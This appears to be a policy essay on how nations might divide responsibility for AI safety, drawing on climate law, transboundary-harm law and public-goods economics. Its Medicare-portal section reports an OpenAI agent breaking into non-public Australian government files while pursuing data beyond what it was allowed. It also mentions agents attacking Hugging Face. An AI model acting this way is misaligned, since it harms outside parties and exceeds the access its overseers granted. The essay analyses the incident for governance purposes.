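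| Country | Share of the risk it creates | Share of world income | Share of the people protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, home of the leading developers | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| B, rich but with few developers | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| C, poor and populous | 10% | 10% | 60% |

If countries pay in proportion to the risk they create, Country A owes 80 million. It owes 50 million if they pay according to income, and 20 million if they pay according to the number of people protected. Country C owes 10 million under either of the first two rules and 60 million under the third. The authority can enforce any of these divisions, but that power doesn't help it choose between them.

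### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Climate negotiators faced a real version of this problem. In Article 3 of the 1992 United Nations climate convention, they agreed that countries should protect the climate "in accordance with their common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and that developed countries should accordingly take the lead. Blomquist and colleagues trace the principle to developing countries' fears that limits on emissions would hold back their industries.

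All parties had modest shared obligations to publish inventories of their emissions and draw up programmes to address climate change. The convention placed further obligations on listed groups of countries. Those in Annex I, the industrialised countries and the former communist states of Europe, had to adopt policies to limit their emissions, aiming to return them to 1990 levels. The richer countries in Annex II also had to provide money to help developing countries meet their obligations. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding targets for developed countries and none for developing ones.

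The principle combines two of the rules for assigning responsibility. The convention's preamble appeals to contribution by recording that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, and "respective capabilities" refers to capacity. The difference mattered because a country can lead on the grounds that it is rich without admitting fault, but if it leads because it caused the problem, it may face claims for damages. When states adopted a similar principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992, the United States was willing to accept a duty to act, but recorded that it accepted no reading that implied liability.

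The lists became outdated. China was not in Annex I, yet it overtook the United States as the largest carbon dioxide emitter in about 2006. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, negotiators kept the principle but added the words "in the light of different national circumstances". They also stopped using the annexes to decide who must cut emissions. Every country now has to set its own target, report its progress and submit a new target every five years. Developed countries should still take the lead and must still provide finance, and the agreement encourages other countries to provide it too. In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice interpreted the added words to mean that a country's status as developed or developing can change.

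Blomquist and colleagues brought this precedent into the debate on AI safety in 2025. They expect a handful of countries to create most of the risk from advanced AI and the consequences to affect everyone. They also cite criticism of treaties that hold all countries equally responsible for a problem they contributed to unequally. They want any global arrangement to include training and technical knowledge for poorer countries, but they don't list who would owe what.

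A division on the 1992 pattern might require every state to report AI incidents and name an office that other governments can contact. States with leading developers would have to inspect those developers, and rich states would have to fund testing in other countries. It would be a mistake to copy the climate lists themselves, because they would exempt China from the duties that matter most. China counted as a developing country in 1992 and is now home to some of the leading AI developers. The Paris version could take account of this change, but it lets each country choose its own target, and a country that hosts a dangerous developer might choose a weak one.

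Another weakness of the comparison is that one badly controlled AI model might do great harm wherever its developer is based, whereas emissions from different countries add up, so a poor country's small emissions do little harm.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues would differentiate responsibilities by the risk of the AI system instead of by country. Under their proposed protocol, low-risk AI would need no internationally coordinated regulation, and developers of higher-risk systems would need a licence based on common safety standards. Only a joint international laboratory could build and run very high-risk systems, and the protocol would prohibit extremely dangerous ones until sufficient safeguards existed. A core group of states could begin, but every state should eventually take part. This approach fits the danger better than a list of countries, although the laboratory would still need funding.

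### The duty to prevent harm to other states

States already have some duties to one another without a treaty on AI. In the early twentieth century, fumes from a smelter at Trail in Canada damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal held in 1941 that no country may let its territory be used so that fumes cause serious injury in another country. Canada was responsible under international law even though a private company ran the smelter.

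In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice applied a similar idea to a failure to warn. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed sailors. The court didn't establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships.

Later cases describe the duty to prevent environmental harm as one of due diligence, meaning that a state must make a proper effort but need not guarantee success. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission set out the duty in draft articles, under which a state should take all appropriate measures to prevent significant cross-border harm from hazardous activities on its territory, or at least minimise the risk. The articles include activities with a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many researchers describe the risk of losing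 control of AI. But they apply only to harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences, so they don't obviously cover a stolen file.

Legal scholars have addressed that difficulty in work on cyberspace. Russell Buchan's *Cyberspace, Non-State Actors and the Obligation to Prevent Transboundary Harm* (2016) argues that states must also act against harmful cyber operations by private parties on their territory. Antonio Coco and Talita Dias's *"Cyber Due Diligence"* (2021) finds a patchwork of existing duties instead of a single rule. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, accepts a narrower duty to stop operations with serious consequences for other states once a government knows of them, but not a general duty to take preventive measures. Some governments doubt that even this narrower duty is binding.

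This reasoning extends quite easily to an AI agent that breaks into a foreign computer, because the victim suffers the same harm whether a person or a program issued the commands. It is harder to apply to a model that a company is still training, because by the time a government knows that the model is harming another country, it is too late to prevent the harm. The case for extending the duty to AI is therefore strongest if governments must find out what their developers are doing, and the lawyers disagree about whether they must. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want a treaty to ensure that no country develops AI that imposes unacceptable risks on the rest of humanity. Such a treaty could explicitly require the inspection of developers.

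### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an agent belonging to the American company OpenAI opened non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The website provided medical statistics to researchers. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the typical safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent first failed to obtain non-public data from another Australian agency. It then got into the Medicare website early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in California).

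OpenAI later explained that the model had sent instructions through the public interface, without a password, and made the server carry them out. The model read parts of program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. It was reviewing past training runs after agents belonging to the company attacked Hugging Face, an American technology firm, in July. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the message almost 36 hours later, confirmed the fault on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September. The dates show where the 92 days went:

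| Period | Days | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it | Up to 54 | OpenAI, by monitoring its agent; Services Australia, by detecting the intrusion |
| From OpenAI's record to its email | At least 29 | OpenAI |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 | Services Australia and the office of its minister |

OpenAI caused the breach, since it built the agent and gave it access to the internet. Services Australia contributed by running a vulnerable website. The portal was a dated legacy system, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported, and the responsible minister asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the breach "not super-sophisticated", which suggests the portal's security was weak. But weak security doesn't make Services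 Australia responsible for the breach, and OpenAI contributed more to it.

The duty and power to act were divided among OpenAI, Services Australia and the United States. OpenAI was best placed to prevent the breach and was the only party that could have reported it in August. It has since begun to monitor models in real time during training, and it told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, so it evidently had the power to do better. Its legal duty was less clear, because Kwon described its disclosures as voluntary and said the company had been trying to work out a standard for them. Services Australia had the duty and power to protect the portal and to read its own email, and the United States had jurisdiction over OpenAI.

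Each side has mostly covered its own costs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on its review of possible incidents. In Australia, public agencies investigated the breach and repaired the system. Under the contribution rule, OpenAI would reimburse at least part of the Australian cost. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences and that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

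It is uncertain whether OpenAI broke Australian law. HeadTopics states that the agent broke no current law. However, Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, didn't directly answer a question about this in November.

The duty to prevent harm to other states does not help Australia much against the United States either. Albanese called the direct implications minor, so the harm probably falls below the threshold for that duty. Australia would also have to show that the American government knew, or should have known, what a private company's agent was doing in June, before the attack on Hugging Face.

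OpenAI did have to answer to a national parliament. On 6 October Kwon appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney and apologised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, The Straits Times, 2026). Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He agreed that the breach might not have come to light without the company's email. The committee also learned that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

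Australian officials had to answer too. In November, at a senator's request, the minister responsible for Services Australia released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which revealed the nine-day delay inside the government.

Australia could get answers from OpenAI, whose headquarters are outside its jurisdiction, partly because the company has interests in Australia. OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre on the outskirts of Sydney, and AI companies want Australia to relax its copyright law so that they can train models on books and music. A smaller country with less to offer might have received only the email.

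The Australian government promised national standards for AI before it learned of the breach, in Albanese, Ayres and Charlton's *AI in Australia's interests*. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident, but it did not publish the review. Albanese promised mandatory reporting of security breaches and independent evaluation of the most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). But the review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a time limit, according to the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

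UA.News's *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a report in the *Guardian*, lists six obligations the government will consider imposing on AI companies. They would have to maintain safety controls throughout a model's development and use, manage serious risks, and keep up with changes to standards and rules. They would also have to notify the government promptly of incidents, allow independent assessments and publish their safety frameworks. The first three obligations concern the duty to act, and the other three would make it easier to hold a company accountable.

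A new regulator could impose penalties, but fines go to the state and don't by themselves compensate victims. The review also suggested a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", for a developer that doesn't take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm. This resembles due diligence in international law, because a developer that took such steps would not be guilty even if its model did harm.

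As of December 2026 these are still plans, and the government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The AI Safety Institute is due to assess models independently, and the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the government will find people with the skills to do it. The law will also depend on companies reporting their own failures, since Services Australia did not detect this breach itself. Companies that report promptly are expected to receive some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics. That gives them a reason to come forward, but it may also reduce the penalty for a company responsible for harm.

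## How contributions add up, and who must therefore act

Australia can require AI companies to report incidents to its government, but it can't make other countries do the same. How much the rule helps on its own depends on how countries' efforts combine. If every report adds to a shared stock of knowledge, the rule is useful even if no other country copies it. If one careless country can undo everyone else's precautions, the rule may do little to protect Australians.

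### Sum, minimum and maximum

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the total of what everyone contributes. The American economist Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared this assumption with two alternatives. If g is the effort that each party makes and G is the amount of the good that results, the three rules are:

Summation: G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ

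Weakest link: G = min(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)

Best shot: G = max(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)

Cutting greenhouse gas emissions contributes to a summation good, because a tonne less from any country has the same effect on the climate. If each landowner on an island maintains one stretch of the sea wall, the wall is a weakest-link good. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so raising any other stretch adds no protection. A vaccine is roughly a best-shot good, because once one laboratory has a vaccine that works well, a less effective one from another adds little.

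Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts global public goods in much the same way, but adds goods that countries supply through restraint, such as by not testing nuclear weapons. Buchholz and Sandler's survey of global public goods also covers milder versions of Hirshleifer's rules, in which the smallest or largest contribution matters most but the others still count.

Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the earlier paper, gives a formula for cases between summation and weakest link. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and multiplies each by a weight:

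G = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

If all the weights are 1, the rule is summation. If the weight on the smallest contribution is 1 and the rest are 0, it is the weakest-link rule. Suppose three countries contribute 3, 6 and 12, and the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Then G is 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, compared with 21 under summation and 3 under the weakest-link rule. Here, a little more effort from the smallest contributor adds four times as much to G as the same effort from the largest.

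### An invented example

Three imaginary countries could all benefit from a public good, and each unit of effort costs 1.

| Country | Most it can spend | What it gains from each unit of G |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 0.8 |
| C | 3 | 0.6 |

Together they gain 5.4 from each unit of the good. Under summation, a unit of effort costs A 1 and brings it 4, so A spends all 12. B would pay 1 to gain 0.8, and C would pay 1 to gain 0.6, so neither spends anything. G is 12, and the three countries' joint net gain is

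(12 × 5.4) − 12 = 52.8

If all three spent as much as they could, G would be 21 and the joint net gain would be

(21 × 5.4) − 21 = 92.4

B would also be better off in that case, with a net gain of 10.8 instead of 9.6. But B would gain the most, 12, if A and C paid and it didn't. This is free riding again, with countries in place of Bob and Sally.

The result is much worse under the weakest-link rule, because B and C still spend nothing and G is therefore 0 whatever A spends at home. But A can pay for all three countries, and if it spends 4 in each, G is 4. A then spends 12 and gains 16, leaving it 4 better off, while B gains 3.2 and C gains 2.4 without paying anything.

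Under the best-shot rule, A spends 12 and B and C spend nothing, so the outcome is the same as under summation. Unlike under summation, however, B and C could not improve it by funding projects of their own. If they spent their 6 and 3 units that way, G would still be 12, and the 9 wasted units would lower the joint net gain to 43.8. If they instead gave the money to A for a single larger project, G would be 21 and the joint net gain would be 92.4.

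So under summation every country is responsible for contributing. For a weakest-link good, the country that does least is responsible, along with anyone who can help it do more. For a best-shot good, the leader is responsible, and the others can contribute money or staff to its project. Under the capacity rule, which gives responsibility to whoever is most able to act, A would be responsible in all three cases. But A would have to do different things in each case, and in the weakest-link case it would have to spend most of its money abroad.

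### Similar countries and unequal ones

Hirshleifer concluded that, compared with summation, the shortfall in a public good tends to be considerably smaller under the weakest-link rule and larger under the best-shot rule. The invented example seems to contradict this, because the weakest-link good was the one that nobody supplied. B and C valued it too little to pay for it, even if their own spending decided the outcome.

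Suppose instead that two countries are identical and each gains v from every unit of the good. Under the weakest-link rule, each must spend 1 to raise G by 1, so the extra unit is worthwhile for each country exactly when it is worthwhile for the pair. Neither can leave the work to the other, because G would fall at once.

Under summation, one unit of effort by either country gives each country a benefit of v. The effort is worthwhile for the pair if v is more than 0.5, but neither country will make it alone unless v is more than 1. If v is 0.8, neither contributes, although both would be better off if both did. Under the best-shot rule, effort is also worthwhile for the pair but not for either country alone when v is between 0.5 and 1. When v is above 1, each country would make the effort if the other did not, but would rather the other made it, so both may wait.

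A best-shot good needs only one country able and willing to supply it, whereas a weakest-link good needs every country to be able and willing to contribute. Because countries differ enormously in wealth and in how much they would gain, inequality may reverse the ranking and make weakest-link goods the harder ones to supply worldwide.

Even similar countries can do badly with a weakest-link good if they don't know what to expect of each other. If one expects the other to spend 2, it would waste money by spending 3. The other may reason the same way, so both can stay at a low level that neither likes. In the correction, Hirshleifer assumes that two parties will match each other up to the most the less willing one would give. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, studied a version in which each party knows only its own costs. They found several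 possible outcomes, and even the best was inefficient. Governments that keep details of their AI inspections to themselves could have this problem.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules and found results strongly in line with Hirshleifer's theory, which predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. But their participants chose in sequence, so those who went later could see how much to match, while governments often have to guess what others will contribute. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the temptation to free ride than about whether countries could coordinate in practice.

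### Privileged groups and large allies

Country A spent 12 units without any agreement because the benefit to A alone was greater than the cost. Olson called a group like this "privileged" in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), meaning that at least one member gains enough from the good to provide some of it even if that member bears the whole cost.

The three countries are a privileged group under all three rules, but only just under the weakest-link rule, where A has to pay 3 for each unit of the good (1 for each country) and gains 4. If A gained only 2.5, it would still act alone under the other two rules but would not pay for everyone under the weakest-link rule.

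Blomquist and colleagues apply Olson's idea to the great powers. A state acting alone might improve AI safety everywhere, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve its own interests and preserve its technological lead. But such standards might leave gaps, for instance in languages that few of its citizens speak. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that uncoordinated decisions by great powers could intensify a race between them and cancel part of the benefit.

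The leading member of such a group tends to pay more than its share. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) explains this with two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that face the same costs. On its own, Big Atlantis would buy 10 units of defence and Little Atlantis would buy 4. Once they are allies, each benefits from the other's forces. If both kept spending as before, they would have 14 units, which is more than Big Atlantis considers worth the cost, so it would cut back until the total was 10. But 10 units are already more than Little Atlantis would pay for, so it buys none and Big Atlantis buys all 10.

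In practice the division is less extreme, because free protection leaves Little Atlantis with more money, and it may spend some of that on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser still expect the larger ally, meaning the one that places the higher total value on the good, to pay a larger share of the costs than it receives of the benefits. That ally need not be the richer one per person.

They compared the theory with figures for NATO, the Western military alliance, in 1964:

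| Country | National income (billions of dollars) | Defence spending as a share of income |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 569.03 | 9.0% |
| United Kingdom | 79.46 | 7.0% |
| Germany | 88.87 | 5.5% |
| Belgium | 13.43 | 3.7% |
| Denmark | 7.73 | 3.3% |
| Portugal | 2.88 | 7.7% |
| Luxembourg | 0.53 | 1.7% |

Among the 14 countries with figures, the United States had about 60 per cent of total income and paid about 71 per cent of total defence spending. Portugal is the clearest exception to the pattern of larger economies spending proportionally more. It had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-highest share of its income on defence. It was fighting wars in its African colonies, which did little to protect its allies. The American figure also includes forces for other parts of the world, so the data only roughly measure contributions to the alliance.

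Olson and Zeckhauser also concluded that an alliance would provide too little of the shared good overall. A large ally can therefore contribute more than its share but still less than would be best for the group.

They expected the imbalance to disappear in a major war, when a country may put whatever its allies save it back into defence. Britain, for example, maintained its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American forces grew. Hirshleifer explained unselfish behaviour in disasters differently, arguing that survival may depend on each person doing their duty, much as under the weakest-link rule. On both accounts, governments might contribute more to AI safety after a serious accident than before one.

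Large allies are harder to identify in AI safety. The countries with the leading developers have the most power to reduce the risk, but they also gain the most from rapid development. If such a country would lose more in sales and influence from strict safety rules than it would gain from the reduction in expected harm, it won't act alone, however rich it is. A country with no developers might value safety more but be able to do less about it.

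### Paying for the weakest link

The eradication of smallpox shows how help can strengthen a weakest link. As long as the virus circulated in one country, it could return to any other. Rich countries that had already eliminated the disease at home helped pay for vaccination in poorer ones, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The donors also benefited, because they could stop vaccinating their own people.

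A donor need not pay the whole cost. In the invented example, B gained 0.8 from each unit of the weakest-link good and C gained 0.6, so both would accept a large part of the bill. Suppose they agreed to raise G to 6 and divided the cost like this:

| Country | Pays | Gains | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.8 | 24 | 13.2 |
| B | 4.2 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 | 3.6 | 0.6 |

All three are better off than they would be without the good, and A gains far more than the 4 it would gain by paying for everything. But B and C would gain 3.2 and 2.4 if A paid for everything, so they have a reason to refuse the deal if they think A will eventually do that. A has to make its help conditional and convince them that it would accept going without the good.

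Help works best when a country is weak on AI safety because it lacks money or skills. A government that wants to inspect AI developers but has no qualified inspectors can use foreign training and equipment. But if a government keeps its rules lax to attract developers, more inspectors won't change its policy, and paying it to tighten the rules might encourage other governments to loosen theirs. Other countries could instead restrict its developers' access to their markets.

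### Three AI tasks

Blomquist and colleagues suggest one or two areas of AI safety as possible matches for each of Hirshleifer's rules. Each match fits only part of the task.

| Task | Rule in the paper | Closer fit |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for assessing safety | Summation | Best shot for writing a standard, often weakest link for enforcing it |
| Basic safety and monitoring in every jurisdiction | Weakest link | Weakest link for deliberate misuse, summation for accidents |
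| New methods of verification and robustness | Best shot | Best shot for discovery, summation or weakest link for use |

The paper compares standards for testing AI with the control of CFCs, chemicals in aerosols that damage the ozone layer. Controlling CFCs is a summation problem because emissions add up. With testing standards, one good one is enough because everyone can copy it, and ten mediocre ones don't add up to a good one. Experts from many countries can still improve a good standard, especially if they know about languages and uses that its writers overlooked.

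Enforcing a standard is closer to a weakest-link problem if developers can escape it by moving, a risk the paper calls "regulatory flight". Suppose safety rules cost a developer 10 million a year and moving to a permissive country would cost 30 million once. Ignoring interest, the move would pay for itself in three years. A large data centre is harder to move than a registered office, so how easily a developer can escape a law also depends on what the law covers. If a country applies its rules to every model sold there, wherever it was built, a company gains nothing by moving abroad unless it is willing to lose that country's customers.

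The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that controls CFCs, restricted trade in them with countries outside the treaty, which made it less attractive to stay out and produce the chemicals for export. A similar restriction on AI products could discourage governments from keeping lax rules, but it would miss models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI, for example, wasn't selling the agent that opened files on Australia's Medicare portal. For dangers that arise before a company sells anything, the rules of the country where it develops the model matter most.

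Incident reporting falls between summation and weakest link. Reports of different faults add to what developers know, but a tenth report of the same fault adds little. Sometimes one missing report matters more than all the others. Australia could not have learned from other companies' reports that an OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal. Each developer therefore has a duty to report that others can't perform for it, even in a group that reports well on average.

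The paper's example of a weakest-link good is basic safety and monitoring wherever companies develop or use AI. It compares this to disease surveillance, since an outbreak in one place can spread everywhere. The weakest-link description fits deliberate misuse well, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack can try several models and use the one with the weakest safeguards. If one model refuses 95 per cent of dangerous requests and an equally capable one refuses 20 per cent, improving the first to 99 per cent will hardly slow that person down.

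Accidents are different, because nobody chooses where they happen. Small independent risks roughly add up, so careful countries make everyone safer even when others are careless. In the earlier example of two developers, the total risk fell when one halved its own risk, even though the other did nothing. A government therefore can't reasonably use a rival's poor record as an excuse to do nothing about accidents.

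The best-shot examples are advances in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, and in robustness, which means making systems work reliably under unexpected conditions. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that governments should concentrate resources on problems of this kind and make sure the solutions can spread worldwide. A breakthrough could benefit everyone, but nobody knows in advance which research group will make it. Suppose three groups work independently, with chances of success of 50, 20 and 10 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

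1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 64%

The two weaker groups raise the chance of success from 50 to 64 per cent. A merged group would do better only if its own chance was higher than that. Merging is therefore the right policy when a problem requires expensive equipment or a large team, but several smaller groups may be better when researchers disagree about which approach will work.

A discovery also protects people only once developers use it. If one laboratory invents a way to prove that a model can't disable its own monitoring, every developer with a dangerous model has to apply it. Responsibility then shifts from the laboratory to the developers that haven't adopted the method and the governments that regulate them.

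### When capable models spread

A task can also change type over time. Preventing misuse of a dangerous capability may begin as a job for one company and later depend on many countries. Open-weight models speed up this change. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the model. Users can often remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies.

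In the following invented timeline, several models become able to help someone make a dangerous virus. Each percentage is the share of dangerous requests that a model's safeguards block.

| Month | Models with the capability | Protection against someone who picks the weakest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One closed model (95%) | 95% |
| 6 | Two closed models in different countries (95% and 80%) | 80% |
| 12 | The same two and an open-weight model (95%, 80% and 10%) | 10% |

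At first, the leader is the only contributor, so its safeguards decide the outcome, and the sum, minimum and maximum are equal. Six months later, the second developer and its government matter most. After a year, the most important decision is whether to publish the open-weight model. Once it is published, better safeguards on the closed models make little difference to a determined attacker. Not every attacker compares models, so those safeguards would keep some value, as in Hirshleifer's formula with unequal weights.

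In months 0 and 6 of this example, countries with no capable developers have no model to safeguard, so they are not weak links. Asking each of them to build the same inspectorate as a country with a leading developer would be wasteful. By month 12 the open-weight model can run in any of them, so they need at least some ability to investigate misuse. The paper's call for basic monitoring in every jurisdiction becomes more important as models spread.

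The lag between the first closed model and the first comparable open-weight model limits how long a leading country can control the danger alone. With a lag of 12 months, the country has time to warn other governments and to support work on vaccines and on screening orders for synthetic DNA. With a lag of three months, it may have time for little more than the warning. Comparing general benchmark scores gives only a rough estimate of the lag, because an open-weight model might match a closed one at mathematics well before or after matching it at the dangerous task.

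After month 12, contributions to the remaining defences add up in different ways. An effective vaccine is a best-shot good. Screening by DNA suppliers is closer to a weakest-link good, since a criminal can look for a supplier that doesn't check. Leading developers and their governments can still help pay for both, and they have a strong reason to start before the capability spreads.

### Formal models of careless development

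Several researchers have used game theory to study why developers might invest too little in safety. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how careful to be, and taking less care helps it finish sooner. The winner's level of care determines the risk of disaster for everyone.

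This rule differs from Hirshleifer's three because neither the lowest nor the highest level of care automatically decides the outcome. But careless teams are more likely to win, so the result is closer to the weakest-link case. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams, greater hostility between them, and better information about how capable each team is can all increase the danger. They modelled a race with a single decisive winner, so their findings apply less well if developers keep overtaking one another.

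Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, proposes a more general test for situations in which rational choices lead to collective harm. It has five conditions:

1. There are several independent parties.
2. Each has two options, one of which harms the others.
3. The harmful option pays better for each party.
4. All of them would be better off if they all avoided it.
5. Agreements are hard to enforce.

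Dasdan argues that AI development meets all five and that coordinating on it is harder than it was for nuclear weapons. The evidence includes the rapid growth of drone use in the war between Russia and Ukraine. That war shows that competition can overwhelm restraint between enemies who are already fighting, but it is weak evidence about companies or governments at peace. The paper is preliminary, has a single author, and was written with AI assistance.

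Its second and third conditions also leave out the differences that Hirshleifer described. Real developers can be more or less careful, and whether they gain from carelessness depends on how their efforts combine. If two similar countries both value a weakest-link good highly enough, each would do best by matching the other's effort, so the third condition would fail. A researcher has to show that the third condition holds for a particular AI risk before concluding that cooperation is structurally blocked.

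Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, looked at companies instead of countries in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that market pressure, liability law and regulation all give AI companies reasons to be careful, but that these reasons are probably weaker than in other industries, partly because customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is.

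They assumed that companies care only about profit, which they considered unrealistic but useful as a worst case. They warned that treating companies this way could be self-fulfilling. They also assumed that the company that develops a system first gains at least a moderate advantage, while acknowledging that companies sometimes do better by entering a market later and learning from the leader. If being first brings little benefit, companies have less reason to cut corners on safety.

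Askell and colleagues listed five factors that make cooperation more likely:

- The companies trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company that cooperates alone loses little.
- A company that exploits the others' cooperation gains little.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

An outside inspector can give each company reason to believe its competitors are running the same tests. If a regulator requires every company to finish its tests before release, a careful company loses less to a careless one.

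In a race with no finishing line, a company that is far ahead has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed, as Askell and colleagues note. If competitors with open-weight models or laxer rules catch up, the leader has more reason to make that sacrifice, and its own safeguards begin to matter less.

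## The argument for starting at national and regional level

A government whose developers lead in AI can use that lead to write rules at home, negotiate with other governments, or both. Blomquist and colleagues suggest beginning at home, with an approach they call "local first", in which countries and groups of countries build their own safety rules and global governance develops from those rules.

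### Five premises

The argument rests on five claims:

1. Many harms from AI appear first in one country or region.
2. Countries already have institutions that can act on those harms.
3. Measures against local harms also reduce global risk.
4. Safety rules in other fields began at national or regional level and later became international.
5. Starting locally keeps it clear who is responsible.

If doctors in one country find that a diagnostic model misses a common tumour, the national regulator of medical devices can order hospitals to stop using it within days, while an international treaty would take years and add little. The regulator already has inspectors, legal powers and a budget, and patients know whom to blame if it does nothing. Once it publishes its findings, regulators elsewhere can use them, and the developer may correct the model for every customer.

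National and regional measures are also still useful if no global treaty follows. If ten countries each write their own rules first and treaty talks then collapse, they still have ten sets of rules, whereas they would have none if they had put all their effort into the treaty. They can also see which set works best before they copy one. Each country can write rules that suit its own people, the advantage that Oates's decentralization theorem describes.

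Blomquist and colleagues describe national rules as building blocks for international governance, not as enough on their own, and concede that advanced AI "may ultimately pose rapid, borderless risks". They also urge governments to keep a sense of urgency, because safety measures will probably be much harder to add once a system is in use.

Existing institutions help most when a harm and its cause are in the same country, which they were not in the Medicare breach. For the most capable models, starting "locally" has to mean starting in the country where the company develops the model, even though the first victims may live elsewhere.

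### The historical claim

Blomquist and colleagues cite nuclear power, aviation and food as fields where safety rules began at national level and international rules followed. The gap between national and international rules varied greatly across the three fields.

| Field | National step | International step | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The United States tightens oversight after Three Mile Island, 1979 | Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1994 | 15 |
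| Aviation | Britain's rules for civil aircraft, 1919 | Paris Convention, 1919 | Less than 1 |
| Aviation | First federal air safety law in the United States, 1926 | Chicago Convention, 1944 | 18 |
| Food | Britain's first general law against food adulteration, 1860 | Codex Alimentarius Commission, 1963 | 103 |

The figures depend on which events count as the start and the end. The American air safety law, for example, came 18 years before the Chicago Convention but seven years after the Paris Convention.

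### Nuclear power

In 1946, before there was a nuclear power industry, American officials proposed a world authority that would own and manage all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* (Washington, 1997) describes how governments later set up a weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957. The IAEA could write safety standards, but unless a country agreed otherwise, it could impose them only on its own operations and on projects that used its help. Its rules allowed for safety inspectors, but it never carried out an uninvited inspection. *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?* (Hibbs, 2017) adds that the agency sought binding standards as early as the 1960s, but its board never agreed.

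On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports that the small release of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health. The commission still tightened its oversight, and the industry changed how it trained operators and planned for emergencies. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* records that, within nine months, companies had formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to promote safety at their plants.

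Some of these lessons spread without a treaty. France improved its control rooms and operator training. The accident also sped up the IAEA's plans for expert teams to review how plants operate, and the agency launched the teams in 1982, according to NucNet's *Three Mile Island Led to Sweeping and Permanent Changes*. This fits the local-first argument well, because a national accident led to national reforms and, three years later, to an international service, although the teams visit only by invitation.

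Binding international rules on safety followed a much worse accident in April 1986, when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread radioactive fallout across Europe. That September, governments adopted two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on emergency assistance. Fifty-one countries signed within hours, and the notification convention took effect a month later. A treaty on the safety of nuclear plants took much longer.

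| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From Chernobyl to the conference that called for a common international approach (September 1991) | 5 years 5 months |
| From the conference to the adoption of the Convention on Nuclear Safety (June 1994) | 2 years 9 months |
| From adoption to entry into force (October 1996) | 2 years 4 months |

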